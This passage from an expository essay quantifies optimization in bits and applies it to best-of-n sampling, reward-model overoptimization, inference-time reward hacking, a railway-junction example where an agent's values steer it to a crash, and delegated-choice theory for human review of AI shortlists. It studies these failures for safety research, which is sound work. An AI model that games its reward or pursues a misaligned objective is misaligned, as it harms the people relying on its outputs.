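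Orderings also matter when we combine the two stages. Suppose the AI writes 64 drafts for the woman declining the wedding invitation, in eight batches of eight. It shows her its favorite from each batch, and she sends her favorite of those. Each stage has a divergence of 1.74 bits, whatever the AI's and the woman's orderings are. But the divergence of the whole process, from the generator to the message sent, depends on how the two orderings are related.

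| AI's ordering, relative to the woman's | Search stage | Selection stage | Whole process | Gain under her ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.74 | 1.74 | 4.58 | 5.40 |
| Unrelated | 1.74 | 1.74 | 3.48 | 2.48 |
| Reversed | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.31 | −0.95 |

The two stages' contributions add up only when the orderings are unrelated. If the orderings are identical, the message is the best of all 64 drafts, and the process moves the distribution further than the sum of the two stages. If they are reversed, the woman undoes part of what the AI did. So we can call the two contributions equal without choosing an ordering, but we can't say what they achieved together without knowing how the AI's ordering relates to hers.

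### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, also from 2023, looked for a measure that would be to optimization what Claude Shannon's theory is to information. It starts from a utility function instead of an ordering. It compares the outcomes a process produces with those of the reference distribution, and sets six formal requirements for the score:

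- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
- The score is zero if average utility is the same as under the reference distribution.
- A process with higher average utility gets a higher score.
- If a process follows one method with some probability and another method otherwise, its score is the average of the two methods' scores, weighted by those probabilities.

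The last requirement, called convex-linearity, means that every outcome has its own score and a process's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. The sequel adds an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be interesting and not weird.

Any score that meets the six formal requirements is just expected utility, in some choice of unit, with its zero moved to the average of the reference distribution. By convex-linearity, the score is an average of numbers attached to outcomes. Because higher average utility must always mean a higher score, those numbers rank all gambles exactly as the original utilities do. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the two sets of numbers can differ only in their zero point and unit. For example, the score could be the gain in average utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, a better and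 a worse one. According to the sequel, some cleverer choice of unit might still be interesting, but the result is fairly strong evidence against that.

This result does not apply to Yudkowsky's bits because they fail three of its requirements. In the sequel's example, three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A process that always reaches the middle outcome has an average utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. One that is equally likely to reach the worst or the best has an average utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The bits also jump when a small change in utility creates a tie, and they are above zero for a process that leaves everything to chance.

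One commenter objected to the requirements by comparing taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, and asked why the robbery should count as less optimization because it brings in less money. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. KL divergence can measure how unusual the successful robbery is, while expected utility reflects how little it pays. A measure of the woman's contribution to her message needs to take both into account.

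### The least displacement that would do as well

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a way to combine them. His measure is the smallest KL divergence needed to get from the reference distribution to any distribution of outcomes whose average utility is at least as high as the process achieved. It doesn't count divergence beyond that minimum, which wasn't needed to reach that utility.

The published formula averages over the reference distribution, which is the opposite direction from the divergence used for the GPT-3 answers. For the best of eight, the formula's direction gives a divergence of 7.10 bits instead of 1.74. The figures here use the same direction as the GPT-3 answers.

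Suppose the woman picks the best of eight random drafts, and utility rises evenly from the worst draft to the best. Achieving the same average utility takes at least 1.73 bits of displacement, so almost none of her 1.74 bits is wasted. Now suppose utility depends only on whether the draft is honest, and half of the generator's drafts are. She ranks every honest draft above every dishonest one and uses charm to decide among the honest ones. She sends an honest draft in 255 cases out of 256. Making honest drafts that common without selecting for charm would take 0.96 bits. The other 0.77 bits come from selecting for charm, which has no value under this utility function.

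Her ordering of the drafts was the same in both cases, but the measure also depends on how much better one draft is than another. Garrabrant's proposal therefore brings back the choice of ordering and makes it more demanding, because the ordering has to rank probability distributions as well as single drafts. Someone still has to decide whether the utilities should reflect the woman's momentary preferences, her considered interests, the designer's objective or the training objective.

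A choice that lowers average utility gets a negative score. If the harm is accidental, the sequel counts the least displacement needed to get back to an outcome as good as the starting point. It suggests scoring deliberate sabotage by the least displacement needed to do at least as badly. A woman who deliberately sends the worst of eight drafts would then score −1.73 bits if utility rises evenly from the worst draft to the best.

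Garrabrant's measure meets the first five formal requirements but not convex-linearity. As a result, it can score a way of choosing messages but not the one message she sent, whereas Yudkowsky's formula can score a single outcome.

It also doesn't divide neatly between an AI and a person. In the example with 64 drafts and identical orderings, if utility again rises evenly, the whole process scores 4.58 bits, while the separate scores for the two stages add up to at most 3.47. Gains in expected utility do add up over successive stages if the utility function and the unit stay the same. Shannon required the information in two independent events to equal the sum of the information in each. The sequel considers a similar requirement natural for optimization, and suggests that the score from a first distribution to a third might have to equal the score from the first to the second plus the score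 from the second to the third. Its authors called successive stages the most interesting direction for future work, but they had not worked out a requirement and did not plan to continue.

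## Best-of-n sampling: counting by the AI's training objective

The person who picked GPT-3's answers for the interview used an unwritten standard. In best-of-n sampling, a program picks the answer, and anyone with access to the program can inspect its standard. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, so that its scores predict which answers people would prefer.

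The reward model's score is the AI's training objective in the sense used here. The program always returns the highest-scoring answer, so the number of search bits depends only on n. The best of 100 answers averages 7.48 bits on the reward model's ordering. A single answer drawn at random averages 1.44 bits, which leaves 6.04 search bits.

The calculation used no information about the reward model, which is a reason to be suspicious of the result. The best of 100 samples would also get 6.04 search bits if the reward model assigned scores at random. To learn whether the search helped the reader, we have to translate the bits into another ordering.

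### From 7.4 bits to 3.2

Suppose the woman's AI writes 100 drafts and sends the one with the highest reward. A draft's true value is its value under the evaluating ordering, such as her considered interests. Assume reward and true value both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. Then, of two random drafts, the one with the higher reward also has the higher true value two times out of three.

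A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compares reward models for robot tasks with human ratings of 1,000 test cases and reports rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.55. But those correlations are across many tasks, and the correlation among answers to a single prompt may differ.

The highest of 100 rewards lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. To get the expected true value, we multiply that distance by the correlation. We then look up what share of drafts lies at least that far out and convert the share to bits:

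reward: 2.51 standard deviations → top 0.61% → 7.36 bits

true value: 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25 standard deviations → top 10.5% → 3.25 bits

The distance shrinks because a draft that ranks first out of 100 is usually both good and overrated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the simplest case, in which the reward equals the true value plus independent noise. If the reward and the true value have a correlation of 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the true value, so only a quarter of the gain in reward is a gain in true value. When each is measured in its own standard deviations, the gain in true value is half the gain in reward, because the reward's standard deviation is twice as large.

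Halving the correlation halves the distance above the average but removes more than half of the bits, because the outer half of that distance accounts for most of them. A bell curve thins out faster farther from the average, so each standard deviation adds more bits than the last. Going from the average to one standard deviation above it adds 1.7 bits, the next adds 2.8, and the one after that adds 4.1.

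| Correlation of reward and true value | Expected true value, in standard deviations | Bits at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 7.36 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 6.38 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 5.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows 1 bit because half of all drafts are at least as good as the average one. Above that 1-bit baseline, the search gains 6.36 bits at a correlation of 1 and only 2.25 bits at 0.5.

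The table gives the bits at the average level, which is slightly less than the average number of bits because a few picks land far above that level and score very high. Averaged over picks, the best of 100 scores 7.48 bits on reward and 3.72 on true value, or 6.04 and 2.28 in search bits.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how much the two orderings differ in practice. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxy then picked the best of n answers, and the gold model scored the pick.

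As n grew, the proxy score of the winning answers kept rising, while their gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The best of 60,000 answers averages 16.7 bits on the proxy's ordering, whatever has happened to its gold score by then.

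The bell-curve calculation can't produce such a fall, because with independent, normally distributed noise, a higher reward always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The fall was gentler with larger proxies.

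The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment relates one training score to another. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people want.

### What later studies add

Gains in proxy reward translate better into gains in gold reward when the proxy is trained on more preference data. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured both gains in standard deviations and calculated the share of the proxy gain that the gold gain did not match. For the best of 64 answers, this share averaged 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The models that wrote the answers and the proxies that scored them had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

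We can roughly convert the matched shares (58%, 75% and 83%) into bits by treating them like the correlations in the table. The best of 64 reaches a level worth 6.7 bits on the proxy's ordering, which corresponds to 3.5, 4.7 and 5.3 bits, respectively, on the gold ordering.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much value a search can gain from a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain can't exceed

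σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Converted to bits, the ceiling rises by about one bit each time the number of comparisons doubles. A search can score any number of bits on its own ordering, but it can't reach further up the human ordering than the data about that ordering allow.

They tested the idea with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxies, the highest gold score from best-of-n grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, although plain log M fitted almost as well. For larger proxies, the predicted form fitted significantly better.

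The scores a reward model gives its own picks are a poor guide to this translation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each selected from up to 405 answers. The standard model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's picks lowest. Measured on their own orderings, all three achieved the same number of bits, since each selected its highest-scoring answer from the same number of answers.

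The result depends mostly on the very top of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected true value of the best of n as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

where Q(u) is the average true value of answers that outscore a share u of the others. The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, as bits do. With n = 100, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time. A reward model can therefore rank answers well on the whole and still return bad ones, if its mistakes are concentrated in that top 1%.

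Whether a very high score means a very good answer depends on the kind of error in the score. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are independent of true value and follow a bell curve, an answer with an extreme score is probably excellent. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, such an answer is probably better than average by only a fixed amount. If huge errors are common enough, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and the answer is no better than a random one. When errors are largest for bad answers, even bell-curve errors can make the chosen answer worse than a random one.

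Such failures can be hard to notice in advance. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built proxies that matched the true reward exactly except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n grew, the winners' true reward still rose and then fell. The paper also lists three other possible patterns, in which more search always helps, always hurts, or hurts at first and then helps.

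Gui and colleagues examined 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The problem appeared in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, where the answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. All six involved writing short programs. With one of the reward models, Starling-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random.

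Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, vary between studies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that accuracy rose and then fell as the program chose among more answers, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models with up to 256 answers and found no statistically reliable fall. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n goes wrong for some combinations of model and reward. Both papers that reported a fall offer more cautious selection rules that avoid it.

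The fall that Gao and colleagues measured is thus a real risk, but it doesn't happen in every setting. Most of this evidence uses gold models or answers that a program can check, and neither is a close substitute for a woman's considered interests.

### The railway junction

A reward model can also agree with people almost everywhere and still lead a search to the worst possible outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study when this can happen. They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a value function, a starting distribution over states of the world and a level of optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. It has to meet these conditions:

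- With zero power, the distribution stays as it was.
- More power never lowers the expected value of the target, which is the value function the optimizer was given.
- As power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where the target is close to its maximum, and the expected value of the target approaches that maximum.

Best-of-n fits this description, with n determining the power. The definition depends only on the agent's own value function, so what people value doesn't affect how the probability is distributed.

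Cross and colleagues call an agent's value function catastrophic if every optimizer that uses it, from any starting distribution, ends up driving human value to its minimum. They then suppose researchers can guarantee that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of states.

Their first theorem covers a finite world in which people consider no state perfect. A catastrophic value function can pass the researchers' test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, that is, whenever the test allows a single disagreement. The proof changes one number in the human values, giving the worst state the highest possible value. If people do consider some states perfect, the agent must also undervalue every one of those, or it might settle on one of them. The second theorem therefore requires the test to allow one more disagreement than there are perfect states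 for a catastrophic value function to pass, provided that people assign at least three different values.

In the example, two trains are approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight, and if both turn, they crash.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value | Bits, human ordering | Bits, agent's ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
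| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Both trains turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The values come from Cross and colleagues, and the bits are calculated assuming that all four settings are equally likely by default. The agent chooses the crash, which scores 2 bits on the agent's ordering and 0 on the human one. A random setting averages 0.85 bits on the human ordering, so the search contributed −0.85 bits on that ordering.

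The same construction works for the 1,024 drafts. Consider a reward model that ranks them by the woman's considered interests, except that it puts her eight worst drafts at the top. It ranks the other 1,016 drafts in the same order as she does, and its rank correlation with her ordering is 0.95. Yet its top eight are the same drafts she would get if its ordering were the exact reverse of hers. In the bell-curve example, by contrast, a correlation of only 0.5 still gave more than 3 bits.

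These theorems show that catastrophic value functions can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Only a very particular kind of error would move exactly the eight worst drafts to the top. The six bad cases out of 65 in the study by Gui and colleagues are better evidence about ordinary reward models. In those cases, the top-scoring programs were correct less often but were not the worst available.

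### Should the AI's own ordering set the count?

The training objective has two advantages as an ordering. A computer can apply it to every draft, so two people who count the bits will get the same number. We can also use it to predict what the search will produce, just as we would predict how the junction agent will set the switches from the agent's values rather than the passengers'.

Counting by the agent's ordering can also reveal danger. On the human ordering, the crash scores 0 bits, and so would a crash caused by a switch that jammed by accident. On the agent's ordering, the crash scores 2 bits, which fits the fact that something steered towards it and would probably do so again. With only four settings, 2 bits is weak evidence of steering, but a search that reaches 16.7 bits on its own ordering is optimizing strongly, whether or not anyone wants the result.

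As a measure of contribution, however, the training objective fails, because it gives the AI the same 6.04 bits however bad the reward model is. Nobody wanted a high reward for its own sake. Developers use the score because they expect it to track something else, and counting by it assumes that it does. (Whether models trained on such scores come to pursue their graders' approval is a separate question.)

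So the reward model's ordering is the right one for predicting what a search will return, but we need another ordering to decide how much credit the AI deserves for a good result.

### What a person can recover from the shortlist

The program could show the woman its eight highest-scoring drafts out of 100 instead of sending the top one. This example again assumes a correlation of 0.5, and also that she always recognizes which of the eight has the highest true value.

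The shortlisted drafts average about 2.9 bits on true value, so the search contributes roughly 1.5 bits. Her pick averages about 6.3 bits, which gives her 3.4 selection bits. Without her, the program would have sent the draft with the highest reward, which averages 3.7 bits. The best of all 100 drafts would score 7.5 bits, so she recovers most of the bits lost to the reward model's errors.

She can't recover the remaining loss, because her favorite of the 100 drafts makes the shortlist only about 43% of the time, and when it doesn't, she has no way of knowing. Huang and colleagues distinguish two sources of loss in best-of-n. The pool may hold no good answer, or the reward model may pick the wrong one. A person choosing from a shortlist can correct some of the second kind of loss but none of the first.

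A human choosing from the AI's shortlist can improve the result only if the shortlist includes at least one good option. At the railway junction, if the agent shows its top two settings (the crash and both trains going straight), any dispatcher who understands the options will take the second and reach the full 2 bits. The person choosing among the 1,024 drafts can recover nothing, because her shortlist holds only the eight worst.

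As a precaution, Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. Suppose the program draws the woman's eight drafts at random from the top tenth by reward. That tenth contains the eight terrible drafts and her 94 best. A random draft from it averages about 4.5 bits on her ordering, and the best of eight such drafts averages about 7. Drawing at random makes the shortlist somewhat weaker when the top of the reward model's ranking can be trusted.

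This assumes that she can see what the reward model missed. Wang and colleagues asked language models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. One family of reward models scored answers with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than answers that admitted uncertainty. Ranking by such scores tends to put confident inventions on the shortlist. If she can't check the details, she may find them convincing for the same reason that the reward model scored them highly. Her choice then adds bits when counted by the reward model's ordering, but few or none when counted by her considered interests.

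## Delegated search: an agent that searches with aims of its own

Developers train a reward model to rank answers as people would, so its errors are accidents. Economists have long studied a harsher case, in which the searcher deliberately pursues a different goal. For example, two companies that plan to merge look for the deal that pays them best. The regulator cares about consumers, but sees only the deal that the companies propose and can only accept or reject it.

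In the theory of delegated choice, the agent searches and the principal decides. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1978 thesis, which found that the principal should give the agent more freedom the closer their preferences are. The principal can't pay the agent more for a better proposal, but she can announce in advance which proposals she will accept.

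### A threshold on the principal's own ordering

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) models an agent that makes n independent draws from a pool of possible solutions. Each solution has a nonnegative value x to the principal and a nonnegative value y to the agent. The agent sees all n draws and proposes the acceptable one with the highest y. The principal sees only that proposal. If no draw is acceptable, both parties get nothing.

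Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a single proposal, which she accepts or rejects by a rule fixed in advance, can reproduce the result of any other procedure, so a longer exchange of messages wouldn't help her.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg compare her result with the highest x among the same n draws, which is what she would get by searching for herself. Some threshold on x gives her at least half of that on average, however x and y are related, even if the agent likes best what she likes least. To set the threshold, she needs to know n and how x is distributed, but nothing about y. They conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing how much the agent gains from the proposal.

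### Why a threshold secures half

The proof comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees n prizes one at a time and can take only one, and any prize he passes up is lost for good. A prophet, who knows all the prizes in advance, takes the largest. Results that compare the two are called prophet inequalities. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn proved that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable fixed threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

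This applies to delegation if we order the agent's draws from highest y to lowest. The agent proposes the first draw that passes the threshold, which is the one the gambler would take. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of arrival, so it holds whatever the agent wants.

Set the threshold θ so that the best of the n draws passes it half the time. Let S be the total expected excess, meaning the average amount by which each draw exceeds θ (counting zero if it falls short), added up over all n draws. The best draw can't be worth more than θ plus all the excesses, so

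average value of the best draw ≤ θ + S

The principal gets at least θ whenever some draw passes, which happens half the time, so this contributes θ/2. Now take any single draw that passes. At least half the time none of the others does, and the agent then has to propose this one, so the principal gets its whole excess. Adding this up over the draws contributes at least S/2:

average value of the accepted proposal ≥ θ/2 + S/2

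The second line is half of the first. The argument holds only if the draws are independent of one another, but it does not involve y.

In general, no rule can guarantee the principal more than half of what she would average by searching herself. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 draws. Nearly every solution is worth 1 to the principal, but one in a million is a jackpot worth 1,000, and the agent prefers the ordinary ones. If she made the draws herself, she would find a jackpot about one time in 1,000 and take an ordinary solution otherwise, for an average of about 2. If she accepts whatever the agent proposes, it proposes an ordinary solution and she gets 1. If she accepts only jackpots, she gets 1,000 about one time in 1,000 and nothing otherwise, which also averages about 1. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that in cases like this, with enough draws and a large enough jackpot, no other rule does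 noticeably better.

### When the guarantee is stronger or weaker

The guarantee improves if x and y are independent and no single value of either has a positive probability. A threshold that the best draw passes with probability 1 − 1/e then secures her at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what she would get without delegating.

If the principal can also see y for the proposed solution, the share rises to about 74.5%. She achieves this with a threshold that rises with y, so she accepts a proposal that suits the agent very well only if it is also very good for her. The proved share for n draws is 0.745 × (1 − 6/n), which exceeds 63% only when n is at least 40.

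These results assume that the agent sees every draw before proposing one, as a program does if it writes all its drafts first. But job candidates and investments often turn up one at a time and are gone if nobody takes them. For that case, Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2022) prove in *Delegated Online Search* that the principal can in general secure only a share on the order of 1/n, because the agent holds out for something better.

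One of their examples has two rounds. The first option is always worth 3 to the agent, and it is worth 8 to the principal a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The second is always worth 4 to the principal, and it is worth 16 to the agent a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. The principal would average 5 if she chose for herself. If she is willing to accept the second option when it is worth 16 to the agent, the agent waits for it even when the first is worth 8 to her, and she gets at most 4. Her best rule is to accept the first option only when it is worth 8 to her and the second only when it is worth 2 to the agent. This averages 4.25, even though she turns down the second option when it is worth 16 to the agent and still worth 4 to her.

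In the hardest cases that Braun and colleagues construct, each of n options is worth 1 to the principal with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. With 1,024 options, a good one scores 10 bits. She would find a good one 63% of the time by herself, for an average of 6.3 bits. When the agent searches, she gets one at most 0.2% of the time, for an average of at most 0.02 bits. Bits and value fall in the same proportion here only because an option can have just two values.

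The losses are smaller if the agent has less reason to wait. If the agent's best option is worth at most α times its worst, the share no longer depends on n and is of the order of log log α / log α. If the principal also never learns what the agent gains, the share drops to the order of 1/α.

Two papers from November 2026 by Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues cover agents who propose several items together. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* shows that the principal can still secure half under a class of constraints that includes a simple limit on the number of items. For constraints such as a budget, *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* proves that the best possible guarantee lies between 41.4% and 48.1%. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a result in which the principal's share approaches 100% as the number of competing agents grows, provided that they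 all draw from similar sets of options.

### Half the value, in bits

Half the value can correspond to far fewer than half the bits. Suppose an AI writes 1,023 drafts of the woman's message declining the wedding invitation, and their value to her is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she read them all, her favorite would be worth 1,023/1,024 on average. A draft has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being worth at least that much, so that value corresponds to 10 bits. Half that value is just under 0.5, which about half of all drafts reach, so it corresponds to about 1 bit.

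The answer is very different if a few drafts are far better than the rest. Under a power law, the share of drafts worth at least v is v⁻ᵃ, where a larger exponent a makes very valuable drafts rarer. A draft worth v then scores a × log₂ v bits, so halving the value lowers the score by a bits, however many drafts the AI writes. The table shows the bits for each fraction of the value of her own search, for 1,023 drafts.

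| How value is distributed | Own search | 74.5% of the value | 63% | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 10.00 | 1.97 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 10.83 | 8.07 | 6.85 | 5.42 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 11.65 | 10.80 | 10.33 | 9.65 |

The first of the ten bits adds as much value as the other nine combined when values are evenly spread, but under the power law the last two add as much as the first eight.

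These are the bits at the average value, which can differ greatly from the average number of bits. The next table shows both quantities for four thresholds, assuming that values are spread evenly and the AI's ordering is unrelated to the woman's. If the AI finds no acceptable draft, she sends nothing, which counts as a value of 0 and 0 bits.

| Drafts she would accept | Chance of a message | Average value | Average bits |
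|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| Top 4.3% | 100% | 0.98 | 5.97 |
| Top 0.39% | 98% | 0.98 | 9.27 |
| Top 0.068% | 50% | 0.50 | 5.98 |

The last row uses the threshold from the proof above, which the best draft passes half the time. The second row uses another rule that guarantees half, which Abdi and colleagues describe in their paper on matroids. This rule sets the threshold equal to the total expected excess.

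The average value she gets is 0.50 in both the first and last rows, but the average number of bits is 1.44 in the first and 5.98 in the last. In the first row she always gets a random draft, while in the last she gets either an excellent one or nothing. The second row has the same number of bits as the last, but its average value is 0.98. We therefore can't work out the average number of bits from the average value, even when we know how the values are distributed.

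It may still give a minimum. With evenly spread values, bits rise faster as value increases, so the average number of bits can't be lower than the bits at the average value. Getting half the value then guarantees an average of at least 1 bit. Under the power law, bits rise more slowly as value increases, so that argument fails. For example, if the woman read all the drafts herself and sent one only if it was in the top 1/4,500, she would send a message about one time in five. She would still get half the value of an unrestricted search, but the average would be 2.8 bits, not the 9.65 in the table.

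The jackpot example is more extreme. An ordinary solution scores 0 bits because every solution is at least as good. A jackpot scores about 20 bits, but jackpots are so rare that the principal's own search averages only 0.02 bits. She gets half the value whether she accepts only jackpots or accepts everything, but she keeps all of those bits in the first case and none in the second.

### Selection bits from a threshold

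By the definition used so far, the woman's selection bits in these examples are zero, because a shortlist of one draft leaves her nothing to choose between. Yet her threshold affects which draft the AI proposes. We can measure this effect by comparing the proposal with the one the AI would have made without a threshold. Suppose she accepts only drafts in the top 1/256, so every accepted draft scores at least 8 bits.

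| AI's ordering, relative to hers | Average bits, no threshold | Average bits, with threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10.83 | 10.69 | −0.14 |
| Unrelated | 1.44 | 9.27 | 7.83 |
| Reversed | 0.001 | 8.32 | 8.32 |

If the AI shares her ordering, the threshold does slight harm because she sometimes rejects the best draft available. If the AI's ordering is the reverse of hers, the threshold gets her one of the best of 1,023 drafts instead of the worst. In the earlier example, where she chose from eight drafts, she could add almost nothing against a reversed ordering because she had no influence over which drafts the AI showed her.

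She can't gain these bits alone. If the AI wrote only one draft, it would pass her threshold one time in 256, and she would average 0.04 bits, which is 1.41 less than if she had accepted it unseen. An AI with an unrelated ordering also adds nothing alone, since its favorite of 1,023 drafts is no better for her than a random one. Together they gain 7.83 bits. Counting the AI's contribution first credits her with all 7.83, while counting hers first gives her a loss of 1.41 and the AI a gain of 9.23. The difference between the two counts is much larger than any in the earlier example of choosing from eight drafts, because here neither contribution helps without the other.

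The threshold works only if the AI takes it into account when searching and the woman keeps to it. She has to turn down a draft in the top 1% even when the alternative is no message. If the AI expected her to accept anything better than no message, it would propose its own favorite among those drafts.

She also has to be able to check x. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), by Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, the agent may misreport a proposal's value and the principal has to pay to inspect it. A threshold backed by inspection can then do arbitrarily badly compared with the best rule, because inspection may cost more than it is worth. If consulting the agent is free, the principal can still guarantee herself a third of what the best rule would give her by using the better of two methods, inspecting the agent's proposal or choosing without the agent's help.

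Thresholds can also fail if the agent has an outside option that the principal can't forbid. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies thresholds that limit how far the agent's interests may diverge from the principal's, and finds that in this case they guarantee nothing useful in general.

The woman can easily check whether a draft is warm, but not whether her friend will find out that the work trip is made up. Her threshold therefore guarantees bits of optimization only under an ordering she can apply by reading the draft.

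### A person who misjudges her own ordering

The principal in these models always knows how much each proposal is worth to her. Song and colleagues study someone who picks from an algorithm's shortlist but makes mistakes about her own preference ordering.

Alice, the driver who confuses routes 1 and 2 one time in ten, takes the best route 90% of the time when she chooses among all three by herself. The table compares this rate with her rate using each of the two maps described earlier. A map of routes 1 and 2 doesn't help her, because it removes only the route she would never have taken.

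| Alice chooses among | Takes the best route | Search bits | Selection bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 90% | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Routes 1 and 2 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Routes 1 and 3 | 100% | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Her judgment is equally good in every row, and she would still confuse routes 1 and 2 if she saw them together. But her selection bits range from 0.40 to 0.79 because they depend on how well the shortlist suits her particular mistakes. We therefore can't use selection bits to compare the skill of two people who saw different shortlists.

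A shortlist of items 1 and 3 is misaligned, because someone who agreed with Alice would show items 1 and 2. To see when misalignment helps, we compare two people who each rank four items, with errors that follow the Mallows model, which Song and colleagues use. In this model, each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order divides the ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 2.7 for an accurate person and 1.1 for a noisy one. The accurate person prefers item 1 to item 2 in 73% of cases and item 1 to item 3 in 84%. The noisy person does so in 52% and 54% of cases. The table shows the average value of the item picked.

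| Value of items 1, 2 and 3 | Person | Shown items 1 and 2 | Shown items 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 2, 1 | Accurate | 73.6 | 84.6 |
| 100, 60, 50 | Accurate | 89.2 | 92.2 |
| 100, 60, 50 | Noisy | 81.0 | 77.1 |
| 100, 99, 1 | Accurate | 99.7 | 84.6 |

The values in the first row come from an example by Song and colleagues. The misaligned shortlist does better there because confusing items 1 and 2 is a serious mistake, and the person confuses item 1 with item 3 less often. In the third row, she makes mistakes almost half the time with either shortlist, so it is better for the alternative to be as good as possible. In the last row, item 2 is nearly as good as item 1, so confusing them hardly matters, and leaving item 2 out removes a good fallback.

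Song and colleagues prove conditions of this kind for two common models of error. Reversing two items in the algorithm's ranking helps if some other item is much more valuable than both, the person is reasonably accurate, and the two items are clearly apart in her own ranking. The reversal hurts if both items are near the top or the person is very noisy. If only her favorite item has any value, the worst algorithm is one that ranks it last and everything else correctly.

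The bit count doesn't reflect most of this. In all three rows where the person is accurate, she averages 1.73 bits with the first shortlist and 1.75 with the second. By that count, the misaligned shortlist is always very slightly better, even in the last row, where it reduces the value she gets by 15%.

One shortlist may also have to serve many people. Song and colleagues used about 5,000 people's sushi rankings to simulate diners choosing, with varying amounts of error, from a menu of three kinds out of five. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, further accuracy reduced the number of diners who did better with the menu than with all five kinds. A diner who reliably recognizes her favorite gains little from a short menu and loses if it leaves her favorite out.

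### When both want the same item

Donahue and colleagues study the aligned case, in which the algorithm and the person are looking for the same best item. They proved that equally accurate partners with independent errors do better together than alone, but the benefit can be small. For example, if the algorithm shows the person two of three items, and both are as accurate as the accurate person in the table above, each would find the best item 66.5% of the time alone, and together they find it 69.3% of the time.

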